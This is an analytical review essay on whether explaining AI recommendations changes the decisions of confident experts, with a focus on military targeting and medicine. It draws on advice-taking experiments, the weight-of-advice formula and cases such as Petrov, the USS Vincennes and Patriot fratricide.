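# Whether explaining AI recommendations changes the decisions of confident experts, in the military and other high-stakes work

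## The question and how changed decisions are measured

Decision-support systems are programs that analyse data and propose an answer or action to a person, who makes the decision. Hospitals use them to flag a likely diagnosis or suggest a dose, courts to estimate the risk of releasing a defendant, and armed forces to identify targets and plan strikes. They are now common in the US military. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reported in 2026 that command headquarters around the world use such software, and that with it 20 people in one Army corps had done the targeting work that took 2,000 people in 2003. With so few people involved, it matters a good deal what each of them does when they disagree with the system.

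One such disagreement took place in the Soviet Union on 26 September 1983. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the command centre for Oko, a satellite system that watched for nuclear launches, when it reported five missiles coming from the United States. Petrov judged the report to be a false alarm, and the National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov* credits that decision with preventing a retaliatory strike. He had more to weigh than the alert alone, recalling in a TIME interview that the AI Incident Database reproduces that the satellites reported the launch "with the highest degree of certainty". Oko was not AI in today's sense, but Petrov, like many users of AI now, had to decide whether to accept a system's output.

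Petrov was right, but suppose the system is right and an experienced officer who is sure of the answer is wrong. Does it help to show the officer the data or the reasoning behind the recommendation? If not, proof of the system's accuracy, feedback on the officer's own errors, or advice given only when it is needed might help. Much legal and ethical writing on military AI neglects this problem because it assumes that people will trust the system too much. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, observes that scholars often expect, frequently without empirical evidence, that people will rubber-stamp whatever a targeting system proposes, and that they overlook other research that has found people reluctant to rely on machines in high-risk settings.

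### What a system can show with its recommendation

If a program labels a vehicle in a drone image as a tank and an analyst thinks it is a truck, the most useful thing the program can display is the source data (the image and any other sensor readings), because the analyst can then identify the vehicle again from scratch. *Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026), a US Army War College monograph, uses the same case to show the limits of this kind of checking. An operator can confirm a tank by reviewing the sensor data, but nobody can confirm in advance that a machine-generated plan will work, and a reading of enemy intent usually rests on incomplete information. For those outputs, an expert can use the source data to check the inputs, such as whether the reported enemy positions are from this morning or last week, but not to settle whether the plan or reading is right.

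A program can also show the weight it gave each factor, for example that the outline of the hull counted most and the heat of the engine only a little. The analyst can then see whether the program relied on something irrelevant, such as the snow around the vehicle, or left out something the analyst knows, such as yesterday's report of decoys in that field. But the weights do not show whether the program read each factor correctly. If it mistook a load of pipes for a gun barrel, a high weight for "gun barrel" will still look sensible.

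To explain a recommendation with similar past cases, the program shows the analyst earlier images that resemble the current one, along with what each vehicle turned out to be. The analyst then judges whether the resemblance holds. This suits experts because comparing cases is much of their work. The weakness is that the program picks the cases, so the analyst may never see a near-identical image in which the vehicle turned out to be a truck.

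Written reasoning lets an expert check each stated fact and whether the conclusion follows from those facts. It is also the kind of explanation that can most easily convince people for the wrong reasons. Pfaff warns that generative models can offer plausible recommendations without giving users access to the underlying reasoning, so a coherent argument is only weak evidence that the answer is sound.

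A stated confidence, such as "92% tank", often appears in the same corner of the screen, but strictly it is not an explanation, because it gives the strength of the system's answer without the reasons for it. An expert can test it only against a track record, by checking whether about 92 in 100 of the vehicles labelled "92% tank" were tanks. Without that record, the expert has only an unsupported claim, which is roughly what Petrov had.

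Any of these displays can go unexamined. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose among AI advisors, cites earlier research in which people who agreed with an AI's conclusion examined its reasoning less closely. If that holds for experts too, the real test of an explanation is when the expert disagrees with the AI's conclusion.

### Four meanings of "confident expert"

The phrase "confident expert" combines several properties that researchers measure differently, and a finding about one may not hold for the others.

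Confidence in one case is how sure a person currently is of their answer to it. Experimenters usually ask people to rate it on a scale. Self-rated expertise is how knowledgeable a person claims to be about a whole field. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) sorted people making personal finance decisions by self-rated expertise. They call those with high ratings "experts" and state that the label implies no credentials, but someone who only skims the abstract could take it to mean financial advisers.

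Professional standing is a person's recorded rank, licence or years in a post. Measured skill is the share of cases with known answers that a person gets right without help. Confidence can differ from both. A senior radiologist may be unsure about a particular scan, and an amateur investor may rate his own knowledge highly but do badly when tested on it. Experimenters who recruit military officers get participants with professional standing, but they can't tell how the confident ones responded to the advice unless they also ask each officer how sure they are before showing it.

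### First judgement, advice, final judgement

In most experiments on advice, a participant answers a case alone, sees the advice, and then gives a final answer. Researchers call this order the judge-advisor system. In the trials in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), for example, participants read a profile of a person, made a prediction with two possible answers, and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then saw an AI's prediction with a written explanation, and had to pick out the features the explanation highlighted to show that they had read it. Finally, they made their prediction and rated their confidence again. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin used the same basic order with cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026).

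Experimenters need the first answer to distinguish a person who took the advice from one who already agreed with it. But the change from first to final answer reflects the recommendation and the explanation together. To measure what the explanation added, experimenters need a second group who see the same recommendation without an explanation. Ideally, a third group would look at the case again with no advice, since some people change their minds just from looking again.

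The design also has drawbacks. Committing to an answer first may make people more likely to defend it, and in much real work the expert sees the recommendation as soon as they open the file. The reading check also ensures a level of attention that can't be relied on in an emergency department at three in the morning.

A questionnaire about trust does not measure whether advice changed a decision. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* separates trust, a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to another party, from reliance, which is acting on that party's advice, and notes that people may accept advice from a system they have reservations about. An officer could also tell a survey that he trusts the software and then overrule it. Confidence ratings can likewise change when the decision does not. A doctor's certainty might drop from seven to five after seeing the advice, but she might still prescribe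 the original dose.

Where the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far a person moved. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose an officer estimates that a convoy has 40 vehicles, the system estimates 80, and the officer settles on 50. The two initial estimates differ by 40, and the officer moved 10 toward the system's, so the weight of advice is 10/40, or 0.25. A value of 0 means the officer ignored the advice, and 1 means the officer fully adopted it. The value is negative if the officer moves away from the advice. When the advice equals the officer's first estimate, the formula divides by zero, so those cases are excluded.

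A plain average of this measure can mislead. If the same officer first estimates 40 for a second convoy, receives advice of 44 and settles on 44, the weight of advice for that convoy is 1. The plain average over the two convoys is then about 0.63, which suggests that the officer moves more than halfway towards the system's advice. A least-squares fit gives about 0.26, because it gives more weight to the convoy with the larger gap between first estimate and advice. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) points out this difference between the two methods, and its own pooled figure for forecasts made with a single workplace AI is 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 0.79). For a confident expert, the cases with large gaps matter most, and a plain average can obscure them if the expert also makes small, inconsequential concessions in other cases.

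### Why agreement is not persuasion

Many decisions have only two options, such as whether an officer fires or holds fire. For these, researchers count switches. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes the "switch fraction" as how often people change their first answer to adopt the AI's. The fraction depends on which cases are included in the denominator.

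In a hypothetical set of 100 cases with two possible answers each, an expert's first answer matches the recommendation in 80. The expert switches to the recommendation in 4 of the other 20. The final decision then matches the recommendation in 84 cases, which a vendor could truthfully report as 84% acceptance. The switching rate is 4% over all cases and 20% over the disagreements, which are the only cases in which the expert could switch to the recommendation.

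*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models this formally, using judges who receive an algorithm's score. A judge follows the recommendation in each case with some probability, J, and otherwise makes the decision she would have made without it. Since that decision will often match the recommendation, J is only a lower bound on how often her decisions agree with it. If her own decisions would match the recommendation at the same rate, a, whether or not she follows it, the observed agreement is J + (1 − J) × a. With J at 0.20 and a at 0.80, agreement is 0.84, the same 84% as above.

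A researcher with a log of only recommendations and final decisions can calculate the 84 but not the 20. This is a serious limit of records from working hospitals and courts, and the main reason to accept the artificial setting of an experiment. Even an experiment can mislead if researchers report a single switching rate across all cases. A group that agreed with the system more often at the start had fewer chances to switch, so it will look more stubborn than it is.

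### When following the advice is right

Changing a decision after seeing the AI's advice can be an improvement or a mistake. There are four possible outcomes, depending on whether the advice was right and whether the person followed it.

| | Person follows the advice | Person does not follow the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Correct use (calibrated reliance) | Algorithm aversion |
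| **Advice is wrong** | Automation bias | Correct rejection (calibrated reliance) |

Calibrated reliance means both accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a system's advice when following it would have been better. Researchers also use the term for preferring a human's advice to equally good advice from a machine. This table cannot show that preference, because a surgeon who ignores the software might have ignored a colleague too. Automation bias is following a system's advice when one's own evidence shows that it is wrong. An operator who followed wrong advice with no means of checking it belongs in the same cell of the table, but that failure is better described as bad information than as bias.

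Real incidents fit these cells less neatly than experiments do. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes how the US Army's Patriot air-defence system misclassified two coalition aircraft in Iraq in 2003, and three people died. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, a human operator had confirmed the engagement. According to the paper, operators' training had relied on rote drills and encouraged a habit of trusting the system. The paper contrasts this with the cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 and killed nearly 300 people, although the ship's Aegis system had correctly tracked a climbing civilian aircraft.

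The Vincennes case is hard to classify as algorithm aversion. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew* reports the official inquiry's finding that the crew misinterpreted the data on altitude, speed and bearing, which is different from reading the data correctly and overruling them. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* adds that when the captain asked about the contact by its track number, he heard that it was descending. The computer had reassigned that number to a US Navy jet, which was descending, so the captain never received the correct information about the contact and could not have rejected it.

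The table also shows why a higher rate of acceptance does not in itself mean better decisions. Suppose that the expert and the system agree on 80 of the 100 cases and are both right in all of them, and that each is right in 10 of the other 20. An expert who never switches to the system's answer gets 90 cases right, and so does one who always switches. An expert who switches in half of the disagreements could get anywhere from 80 to 100 right, depending on which half. An explanation needs to help the expert identify the disagreements in which the system is right.

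*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows how an overall score can mislead. Its AI was right in 75% of trials. Participants relied on it appropriately in 61.8% of trials when they saw only its overall advice, and in 66.9% when they also saw explanations and separate advice for each type of input data. Splitting the results by whether the advice was right showed that the richer displays had changed how often people followed the AI without making them better at telling good advice from bad. Someone who accepted every recommendation would have scored 75%, higher than any of the four groups in the experiment. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, objects more generally that people who always follow an accurate system perform better but are merely complying.

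The two kinds of error also differ in seriousness. If Petrov had accepted one wrong report, no number of correct acceptances would have made up for it, but a percentage that counts every case equally doesn't reflect this. Filling in the table also requires knowing the correct answer in each case. Experimenters know it for a photograph of an aircraft or a scan with a confirmed diagnosis. For a battle plan it may never be known because, as Pfaff notes, a plan that failed may still have been the best available.

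## Why a confident expert might reject an explained recommendation

An officer who rejects a system's advice may be stubborn, or she may be acting sensibly given what she believes about her own accuracy and the system's. For numerical estimates, a short formula helps distinguish the two.

### How much weight the advice deserves

Suppose an officer estimates that a convoy has 60 vehicles and the system estimates 80. Assume that neither tends to guess too high or too low, and that their errors are independent, so the size of one party's mistake tells you nothing about the other's. Let σe be the typical size of the expert's error and σa the typical size of the system's (strictly, the standard deviations). If the officer gives the advice a weight of w, the average squared error of her final estimate is

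(1 − w)² × σe² + w² × σa²

and this is smallest when

w = σe² / (σe² + σa²)

*The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* (Bednarik and Schultze, 2015) derives the same rule, written as the weight a person should put on their own estimate. A system as accurate as the officer should get a weight of 0.5, and one with a third of her squared error should get 0.75. As long as the officer and the system both make some errors, both estimates should get some weight.

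But the officer doesn't know either error, so she has to estimate both. Suppose her typical error is 10 vehicles, but she thinks it is 5. The system's typical error is 6, but she has never seen its results and assumes it is 12.

| What the officer believes | Her own error | The system's error | Weight she gives the advice | Actual error of her final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 5 | 12 | 0.15 | 8.6 |
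| After she sees and believes the system's track record | 5 | 6 | 0.41 | 6.4 |
| After she also learns her own true error | 10 | 6 | 0.74 | 5.1 |

Her final estimate for the convoy would be 63, then 68, then 75. She uses the right formula every time, but in the first row she puts the wrong numbers into it.

She misjudges each error by a factor of two, so learning only her own true error would also have raised the weight to 0.41. The AI's track record is probably easier to supply, because a developer can publish test results, while few workplaces measure the errors of their senior staff. Some experimenters, however, have given experts feedback on their own errors. The overconfidence in the example is realistic, at least for medicine. London, in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence*, writes that health professionals routinely overestimate their ability at diagnosis and prediction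 and undervalue statistical methods.

In the middle row, an officer who believes the track record but still overrates herself has an error of 6.4. She would do better by copying the system's answer every time (6.0) or by averaging her answer with the system's (5.8). Bednarik and Schultze show more generally that weighting by ability works best when people judge their relative ability fairly well, and that someone who badly overrates herself can do better with a cruder rule.

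The result also depends on the assumption that the officer's and the system's errors are independent. If both estimates come from the same blurred image, they will tend to be wrong in the same way, so an expert adds most when she has information that the system lacks. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, the best weight on the system's estimate rises to 0.92, and the final error is barely below the system's own 6.0.

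### What an explanation can change

Many of the most important decisions are choices between distinct options. An officer deciding whether to fire, for example, must choose one or the other. If the two answers are equally likely and she and the system err independently, she should switch to the system's answer whenever it is right more often than she is. Suppose the system is right in 85% of cases and she is right in 70%, but she thinks she is right in 90%. By her figures, the system is right in only 39% of their disagreements, so she never switches, even though it is actually right in 71% of them.

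Small gains in trust may therefore change no decisions. If an explanation raises her estimate of the system's accuracy from 75% to 85%, she will report more trust in a questionnaire but make the same decisions, because the estimate must pass 90% before she will follow the system over her own judgment. Where a wrong strike is much worse than a missed one, she would need even more confidence in the system to switch from "hold" to "fire".

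An explanation changes neither error term in the formula. A program that mistakes one truck in ten for a tank still does so when it highlights the hull. But an explanation can let the expert check the case at hand. Suppose the source data show that the system counted the convoy from two-day-old images, and that its typical error with images that old is 30 vehicles instead of 6. The best weight on its advice is then 0.10, which gives a final error of 9.5. If the officer had relied on the general track record and kept the weight at 0.74, her error would have been about 22. The explanation helps her a lot by leading her to reject the recommendation.

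An explanation can also raise the expert's opinion of the system without giving her anything to check, as a fluent paragraph might. Because she underrates the system, trusting it more would improve her average results, but only by luck, since the same paragraph would raise her opinion of a poor system just as much.

### Why people keep their own answers

The formula takes the expert's beliefs about accuracy as given, but psychologists have studied where those beliefs come from, mostly in experiments where students receive advice from other people. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked 30 undergraduates for the dates of 15 historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. The students then saw another student's estimate for each event and answered again, with a bonus for accuracy. The advisers were about as accurate as the participants, and Yaniv calculated from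 the true dates that the best average weight on the advice was 0.44. The participants gave it 0.27 on average, and 28 of the 30 gave it less than half.

Yaniv argues that people discount advice because they can see their own reasons but not the adviser's. A student who half remembers a lecture on Victorian shipping has some support for her date, but she can't see what supports the adviser's. Yaniv and Kleinberger had already found the same discounting, which they call egocentric, in *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (2000).

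The best theoretical argument for explanations is that if people discount advice because they can't see the reasons behind it, showing them the reasons should help. But Yaniv never showed participants an adviser's reasons, so his experiments don't test this, and his results for the more knowledgeable participants are discouraging. He split the students by the accuracy of their first answers. The more accurate half gave the advice a weight of 0.20, and the less accurate half gave it 0.33. Some of that difference is justified, since people who know more should change their answers less. Yaniv also suggests that they recall more evidence for their own view. If so, an explanation has to outweigh more evidence when the reader is a cardiologist with 20 years of cases to draw on.

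Yaniv's second study, with 48 participants, varied how far the advice was from their first answers. Among the more knowledgeable half, the weight given to advice fell from 0.33 when it was nearby to 0.17 when it was distant. Among the less knowledgeable half, it stayed between 0.44 and 0.53. The formula does not account for distance. Ignoring distant advice can be sensible because it may be badly wrong, but a large gap may also mean that one's own answer is. The more knowledgeable participants gave advice the least weight when it could have most improved or worsened their answers.

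Yaniv cites a 1995 experiment by Lim and O'Connor in which people combined their own forecast with a statistical one and gave their own about twice the weight. He found similar weighting with human advisers, so the discounting probably doesn't reflect a particular dislike of machines.

Yaniv doubts that his participants were just defending an answer they had committed to, because they answered in private and didn't have to justify themselves to anyone. But a surgeon who has told her team the plan would have to admit a mistake in front of colleagues to change it, even if the recommendation came with an explanation. The explanation might still give her a respectable reason to change her mind, which a bare recommendation would not.

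Yaniv and Kleinberger also found that people form an opinion of an adviser quickly and revise it unevenly, so a good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain. An expert who sees a system make one obvious mistake may give its advice too little weight for a long time, even if the system is wrong no more often than its published error rate.

Some of this resistance to advice may be reasonable. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, a thesis chapter on advice-taking, points out that outside these experiments, being too trusting can do people serious harm. A habit of caution may therefore be worth keeping even if it loses them a few shekels in the laboratory.

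### Power and confidence

Senior people may discount advice more than others do for reasons unrelated to skill. *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (See, Morrison and colleagues, 2011) reports four studies that tested this. In one experiment, 254 adults guessed the value of the coins in three jars. One group then wrote about a time when they had power over others, another about a time when they lacked it, and a third about their recent meals. Everyone then rated their confidence, saw another person's answers (which were always correct to the nearest dollar) and gave final estimates.

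The people who had spent a few minutes writing about having power gave the advice a weight of 0.19, compared with 0.28 for those who had written about lacking power and 0.26 for those who had written about meals. They were also more confident in their first guesses, at 4.32 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.90 for those who had written about lacking power, but their guesses were no more accurate.

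A later experiment with 126 students used real advice of mixed quality on university tuition fees. The high-power group again gave the advice less weight (0.19 against 0.25). The high-power group's final estimates were off by $10,015 on average, compared with $8,748 for the low-power group. This difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.086), although the paper's abstract describes the high-power participants as less accurate. The low-power group came significantly closer to the accuracy they would have achieved by always averaging their own estimate with the advice.

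The evidence from people with real authority is more limited. See and colleagues surveyed 208 people about to start business school, most of them still in full-time jobs, and asked their coworkers how open they were to advice. Those who reported more power over pay, hiring and decisions were rated slightly less open (a standardised coefficient of −0.12 after adjusting for other factors). These ratings measured their reputation among coworkers and didn't test whether advice changed their decisions. No adviser gave reasons in any of the four studies. A colonel's rank may plausibly make her more confident and less willing to change her mind, but these studies can't show by how much, or whether an explanation would make any difference.

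### When the expert is right to resist

*An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) lists five causes of algorithm aversion: a desire for control, moral or emotional discomfort, a belief that certain experts have knowledge no algorithm has, ignorance of why algorithms perform well, and a harsher reaction to an algorithm's errors than to a person's. Explaining a recommendation does little to address most of these. The belief in experts' special knowledge is sometimes correct, and Sunstein and Gaffe accept that there may be good reason to prefer the human in a particular case.

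The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example in 1954. A formula predicts with a probability of 0.9 that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but you then learn that he has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would then reject the formula, because it doesn't account for the broken leg, which will keep him at home. You know that the system's error on this case is far larger than its average error.

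The example is persuasive because the fact is easy to verify, plainly decisive and missing from the formula. Most reasons experts give for overriding a formula are weaker. A clinician who says "something about this patient worries me" may have noticed a real cue or nothing at all. Meehl later warned, with Robyn Dawes and David Faust, that clinicians who are free to override a formula find too many exceptions and do worse than the formula alone.

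Explanations are useful here because a display of the factors the program weighed shows whether it already had the fact that the expert is relying on. She should override the program if it lacked that fact, but if it had the fact, she can't cite it as something the program missed. She can't learn this from the program's track record, which is an average over cases that mostly had no such complication.

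Petrov's decision in 1983 shows that an expert can have several kinds of reasons at once. Kovite (2019), in *I, Black Box*, lists the reasons Petrov gave. An American first strike of only five missiles made no sense, and ground radar showed nothing. Those were facts about the case that the satellite warning did not reflect. Petrov also didn't yet trust the system because it was new, which is a judgement about its track record, and the alert had passed its verification checks suspiciously fast. Kovite, a military lawyer, suspects that the "funny feeling" Petrov also reported influenced the decision more than any of these reasons.

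Daniel Kahneman, who had long studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who studied the skill of firefighters and other experienced professionals, tried to settle their differences in a joint article in 2009. They agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough that cues reliably predict outcomes, and the expert must have practised in it for a long time with prompt, clear feedback. They also agreed that a person's confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold.

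An anaesthetist meets both, since she sees within minutes what a dose has done. So might an analyst who labels hundreds of vehicle images a week and later learns what each one was. A commander approving strikes usually doesn't. She may make few such decisions in her career. If she fires, the damage assessment may arrive days later and rest on the same kind of imagery that led her to fire. If she holds fire, she may never learn whether the target was real. Exercises offer quicker feedback, but only on situations the designers thought of. An officer could have excellent intuition about whether a road will carry tanks and poor intuition about what the enemy will do next, and feel equally sure of both.

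Recent experience can make this worse. Kovite describes US soldiers in Afghanistan in 2011 who had been attacked in the same area every day for a week. They then saw what they took to be armed men building a fighting position, and their commander authorised an air attack. The "men" were girls cutting grass with sickles. During that week the soldiers had become used to expecting danger, but had not practised recognising when there was none.

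When outcomes are rare, late or never known, developers also have little to test the system on, so nobody can say whether its typical error is 6 or 12. The expert's confidence is least reliable in these decisions, but the system has no track record that should change her mind.

### Is a tested record enough?

Suppose the system has a good track record, and the expert knows of no decisive fact about the case that it has missed, but she still can't see why it recommends what it does. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether she should follow the recommendation.

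London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, argues that in medicine tested accuracy can matter more than explanation. A full justification would ground a recommendation in known causes and the principles of the field, which medicine often can't do for its own treatments. Doctors were right to prescribe aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, because it worked. If a hospital chooses a less accurate program because it provides explanations, some patients will get worse care, and the explanations may not be well founded anyway.

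Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, reaches a similar view of weapons, but he cares most about whether a trained person can predict what the system will do. He compares an AI system to a combat dog. The dog can't explain itself, but a handler who has trained with it can predict its behavior better than an animal psychologist who knows far more about dogs in general. Wood argues that explanations mainly help the engineers who design systems and investigate faults. In combat there may be no time to read them, and they may lead commanders to think that anyone can operate the system without long experience of it. Explanations can also mislead. Wood describes an image classifier, discussed by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, that produced nearly the same heat map as evidence that a picture showed a Siberian husky and as evidence that the same picture showed a flute.

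Wood's example from war supports his argument less well. He attributes the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 to failures of teamwork between people and machines, and says that explainable AI was irrelevant. But the captain never received the correct data that his ship's system held, and displaying source data clearly is a kind of explanation.

The case for requiring reasons starts with the officer's responsibility for errors. If a strike she approved goes wrong, she has to answer for that strike, whatever the system's overall track record. If the system is right 95% of the time, she can cite that figure to explain to an investigator why she trusted it, but not why this building was a target. With only that figure, her staff also have no reasoning to dispute before the strike.

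Kovite describes such a dispute before US forces struck a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz in 2015. A member of the gunship's crew asked whether the people outside might be civilians, and someone on the ground replied that they were hostile because the Taliban controlled the compound. That answer assumed what the crew member was questioning. Because the reason was stated, someone could have noticed that it was circular. Nobody did, and about 40 civilians died, so stating a reason doesn't guarantee that anyone will catch a flaw in it.

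Defenders of tested reliability can reply that people are bad at giving reasons too. In one experiment that Kovite recounts, researchers asked people which of two photographed women they found more attractive, then sometimes secretly swapped the pictures. Participants noticed only a quarter of the swaps, and those who missed them readily explained a choice they had not made. If we let officers act on judgements they can't accurately explain, it seems odd to ask more of a machine with a better record. Kovite concludes instead that AI able to explain its decisions might be easier to correct than a person.

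I don't think the photograph experiment settles it.

An investigator reviewing an officer's decision needs claims that someone else can check, such as that six hours of drone footage of the building showed no children. She doesn't need a faithful account of the officer's thinking. An AI system can supply such claims even if they don't fully explain how it reached its answer, provided they are true and relevant to the case.

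The reliability side's better reply is that a track record is itself a reason that can be checked. An officer could say that the system had been right in 97 of 100 similar cases, that she had confirmed its images were recent, and that she knew of nothing that set this case apart. That answer is more responsible than a hunch, and arguably better than a fluent explanation that nobody tested.

The weak point in London's argument is its assumption that new cases will be similar to past ones. The human body doesn't change to make aspirin fail, but an enemy who learns how a targeting system recognises tanks will start disguising them, and last year's results will then overstate the system's accuracy. The argument is therefore strongest for work like reading scans, where there are many cases, the right answer usually becomes known and conditions change slowly. In war, an officer has more need to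 see the source data behind each recommendation, because the enemy may no longer fight as it did when the system's track record was built up.

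## Experiments with members of the public

Much of the evidence on explanations comes from students and people recruited online, because researchers can pay hundreds of them to answer questions with known answers, which they can rarely do with colonels or surgeons. Almost none of these participants were professionals in the task, but some experimenters recorded how much participants claimed to know, how well they scored on a test, or how sure they were of an answer.

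### Overconfident players and a bar chart

The most direct early test, *I Can Do Better Than Your AI* (Schaffer, O'Donovan and colleagues, 2019), came from the US Army Research Laboratory and the University of California, Santa Barbara. In the study, 529 people played the Diner's Dilemma online, a game in which three diners repeatedly order either a hot dog or a lobster and split the bill equally. If all three order hot dogs, each scores 20 points. If all three order lobster, each scores 13.33. But a player who orders lobster while the others order hot dogs scores 24, because the others pay for most of the lobster.

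In a single round, ordering lobster always gives the player a better result. But the other two diners, both simulated, tended to copy the player's previous order, so ordering lobster in one round could lead to all three ordering it in the next. The simulated diners sometimes ordered lobster after the player had ordered a hot dog, or a hot dog after the player had ordered lobster. How often they did so changed between the three games, and the player had to work out what kind of diners they were facing.

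An adviser called the Dining Guru did the same calculation, estimating how the other diners would respond to each dish and recommending the one with the higher expected score. Players saw the recommendation only if they moved the mouse over the adviser's picture. For some players, a bar chart of the expected points from each dish appeared above the recommendation as an explanation. Schaffer and colleagues also varied how many errors the adviser made and whether players first had to enter their own estimates of the other diners' behaviour.

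Most players would have chosen better by following the adviser. The error-free version picked the best dish in 78% of rounds and the most error-prone version in 60%, compared with 59% for the players.

Before the game, participants rated how familiar they were with this kind of puzzle. After some training, they took an 11-question test on the rules and on which dish to order in a given situation. People who claimed more familiarity scored lower on the test (a standardised coefficient of −0.30) and made slightly fewer good moves. They also reported more trust in the adviser (0.24) but followed it less (−0.29), so a questionnaire alone would have given a wrong picture of who was using the advice.

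Schaffer and colleagues detected an effect of the bar chart only among the quarter of players who claimed the least familiarity. These players followed the adviser in about 30% of rounds without the chart and about 40% with it. Each of the other three quarters had between 118 and 136 players, spread across both versions of the display, so the study could have missed a small effect in them. A significant result in one group and not in the others also doesn't prove that the chart's effect differs between groups.

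These percentages count the rounds in which a player's order matched the adviser's latest recommendation, which averaged 33% in Schaffer and colleagues' experiment. They don't show how often players switched, because players never committed to an order before seeing the advice. Choosing dishes by coin toss would produce a match about half the time, so the 33% probably includes many rounds in which the player never looked at the advice. The U.S. Army's *Most people overlook artificial intelligence despite flawless advice* (2019) describes the result as two-thirds of decisions disagreeing with the AI, which makes it sound as if players had read the advice and rejected it.

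Halfway through the game, everyone had to estimate how the other diners had been behaving. Among the players who claimed the most familiarity, those who had the chart gave worse estimates. Schaffer and colleagues call this automation bias, but these players did not follow the adviser any more often, so the chart may simply have distracted them.

Schaffer and colleagues suggest that some people who said they trusted the adviser and then ignored it were being polite to the researchers, and that others thought the advice was good but believed they could do better. A chart of expected points doesn't show overconfident players how often they are wrong.

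The experiment is good evidence about overconfident novices, who are common in real organisations, but poor evidence about experts. The players who felt most knowledgeable were on average less skilled, whereas a cardiologist who feels knowledgeable about heart rhythms usually is. None of the players had years of practice at the game or a professional reputation to protect. They were also shown a bar chart, which is hardly the kind of explanation that worked in earlier research cited by Schaffer and colleagues. There, experienced people in fields such as auditing and financial analysis did accept advice if it came with a strong argument from their own field.

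### How sure people are of one answer

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, measured people's confidence in each answer directly. They gave 27 master's students in science and engineering puzzles, each a grid of shapes with one panel missing and eight candidates to fill it. For each puzzle, students chose an answer and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. Finally, they saw an explanation, either a paragraph of written reasoning or a heat map of the parts of the image that had most affected the AI's answer, and could change their answer again.

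The main strength of this design is that it separates the recommendation from the explanation. It also let the researchers calculate how often students switched to the AI's answer in the 206 cases where their first answer differed from it. Students who had rated their confidence at 1 switched 81.8% of the time, compared with 35.9% for those who had rated it at 5.

After adjusting for whether each side was right, the odds of switching fell by about 42% with each extra point of confidence (95% confidence interval 25% to 55%). Odds compare the chance of switching with the chance of not switching, so a switching rate of 81.8% means odds of about 4.5 to 1 in favour, and a rate of 35.9% means nearly 2 to 1 against. Cohen and colleagues ran this analysis after seeing the data and did not assign confidence at random, so some other difference between students or puzzles could explain part of the drop.

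The AI's recommendation made the students more accurate, but the explanation didn't. Their average accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer, and was 48.8% after they saw the explanation. Their confidence barely changed when they saw the answer (3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation, although their answers were no better. Some of that extra confidence may have come from the extra time, since no students looked at the puzzle a third time without an explanation.

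The screen also told students that the AI had been right about 76% of the time in the past. That figure was misleading for disagreements, where the paper's percentages imply that the AI was right in 108 of 206 cases, or 52%. Always switching to the AI's answer would have got those 108 right, and never switching would have got at most 98. The students, who switched in some cases, got 103 right before the explanations and 100 after them. The difference is small and may be due to chance, but the explanations clearly didn't help the students choose when to switch.

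Confidence in a puzzle answer is very different from an officer's confidence in a target. These students were right barely a third of the time on their own and had no reason to think they were good at such puzzles. Cohen and colleagues found no sign that confident students responded differently to heat maps and written reasoning, but 27 people are too few to rule out a difference.

People with no answer of their own can behave very differently from Schaffer's players. IBM's *Why wrong AI advice makes people more certain* describes experiments that asked participants about small details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. The questions were chosen because the AI nearly always got them wrong. Participants working alone answered 27.5% correctly, while those with access to the AI answered 9.2% correctly and were more confident. The experiments did not involve explanations, but they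 suggest that the public's resistance to advice depends heavily on whether people think they already know the answer.

### Written reasoning

A language model can produce a paragraph of reasons for almost any answer. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) calls such an explanation plausible if people find it coherent, faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer, and useful if it helps people achieve their goals.

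In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Army and university researchers tested whether plausible reasons are also useful (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026). They recruited 320 people online and published their hypotheses before collecting data. Half the participants judged whether a secondary-school student would pass a class, from facts such as age, absences and weekly study time. The other half judged whether a person earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was right in roughly 67% to 76% of cases. A quarter of participants saw only the prediction. The rest also saw reasons, which the researchers had asked the model to write in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

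The reasons didn't change accuracy, but they made people follow the AI more often than when they saw only its prediction. This increase was clearest for the neutral style. Exaggerated prose may have put some readers off. Marusich and colleagues had expected the most persuasive text to raise reliance the most and damage accuracy.

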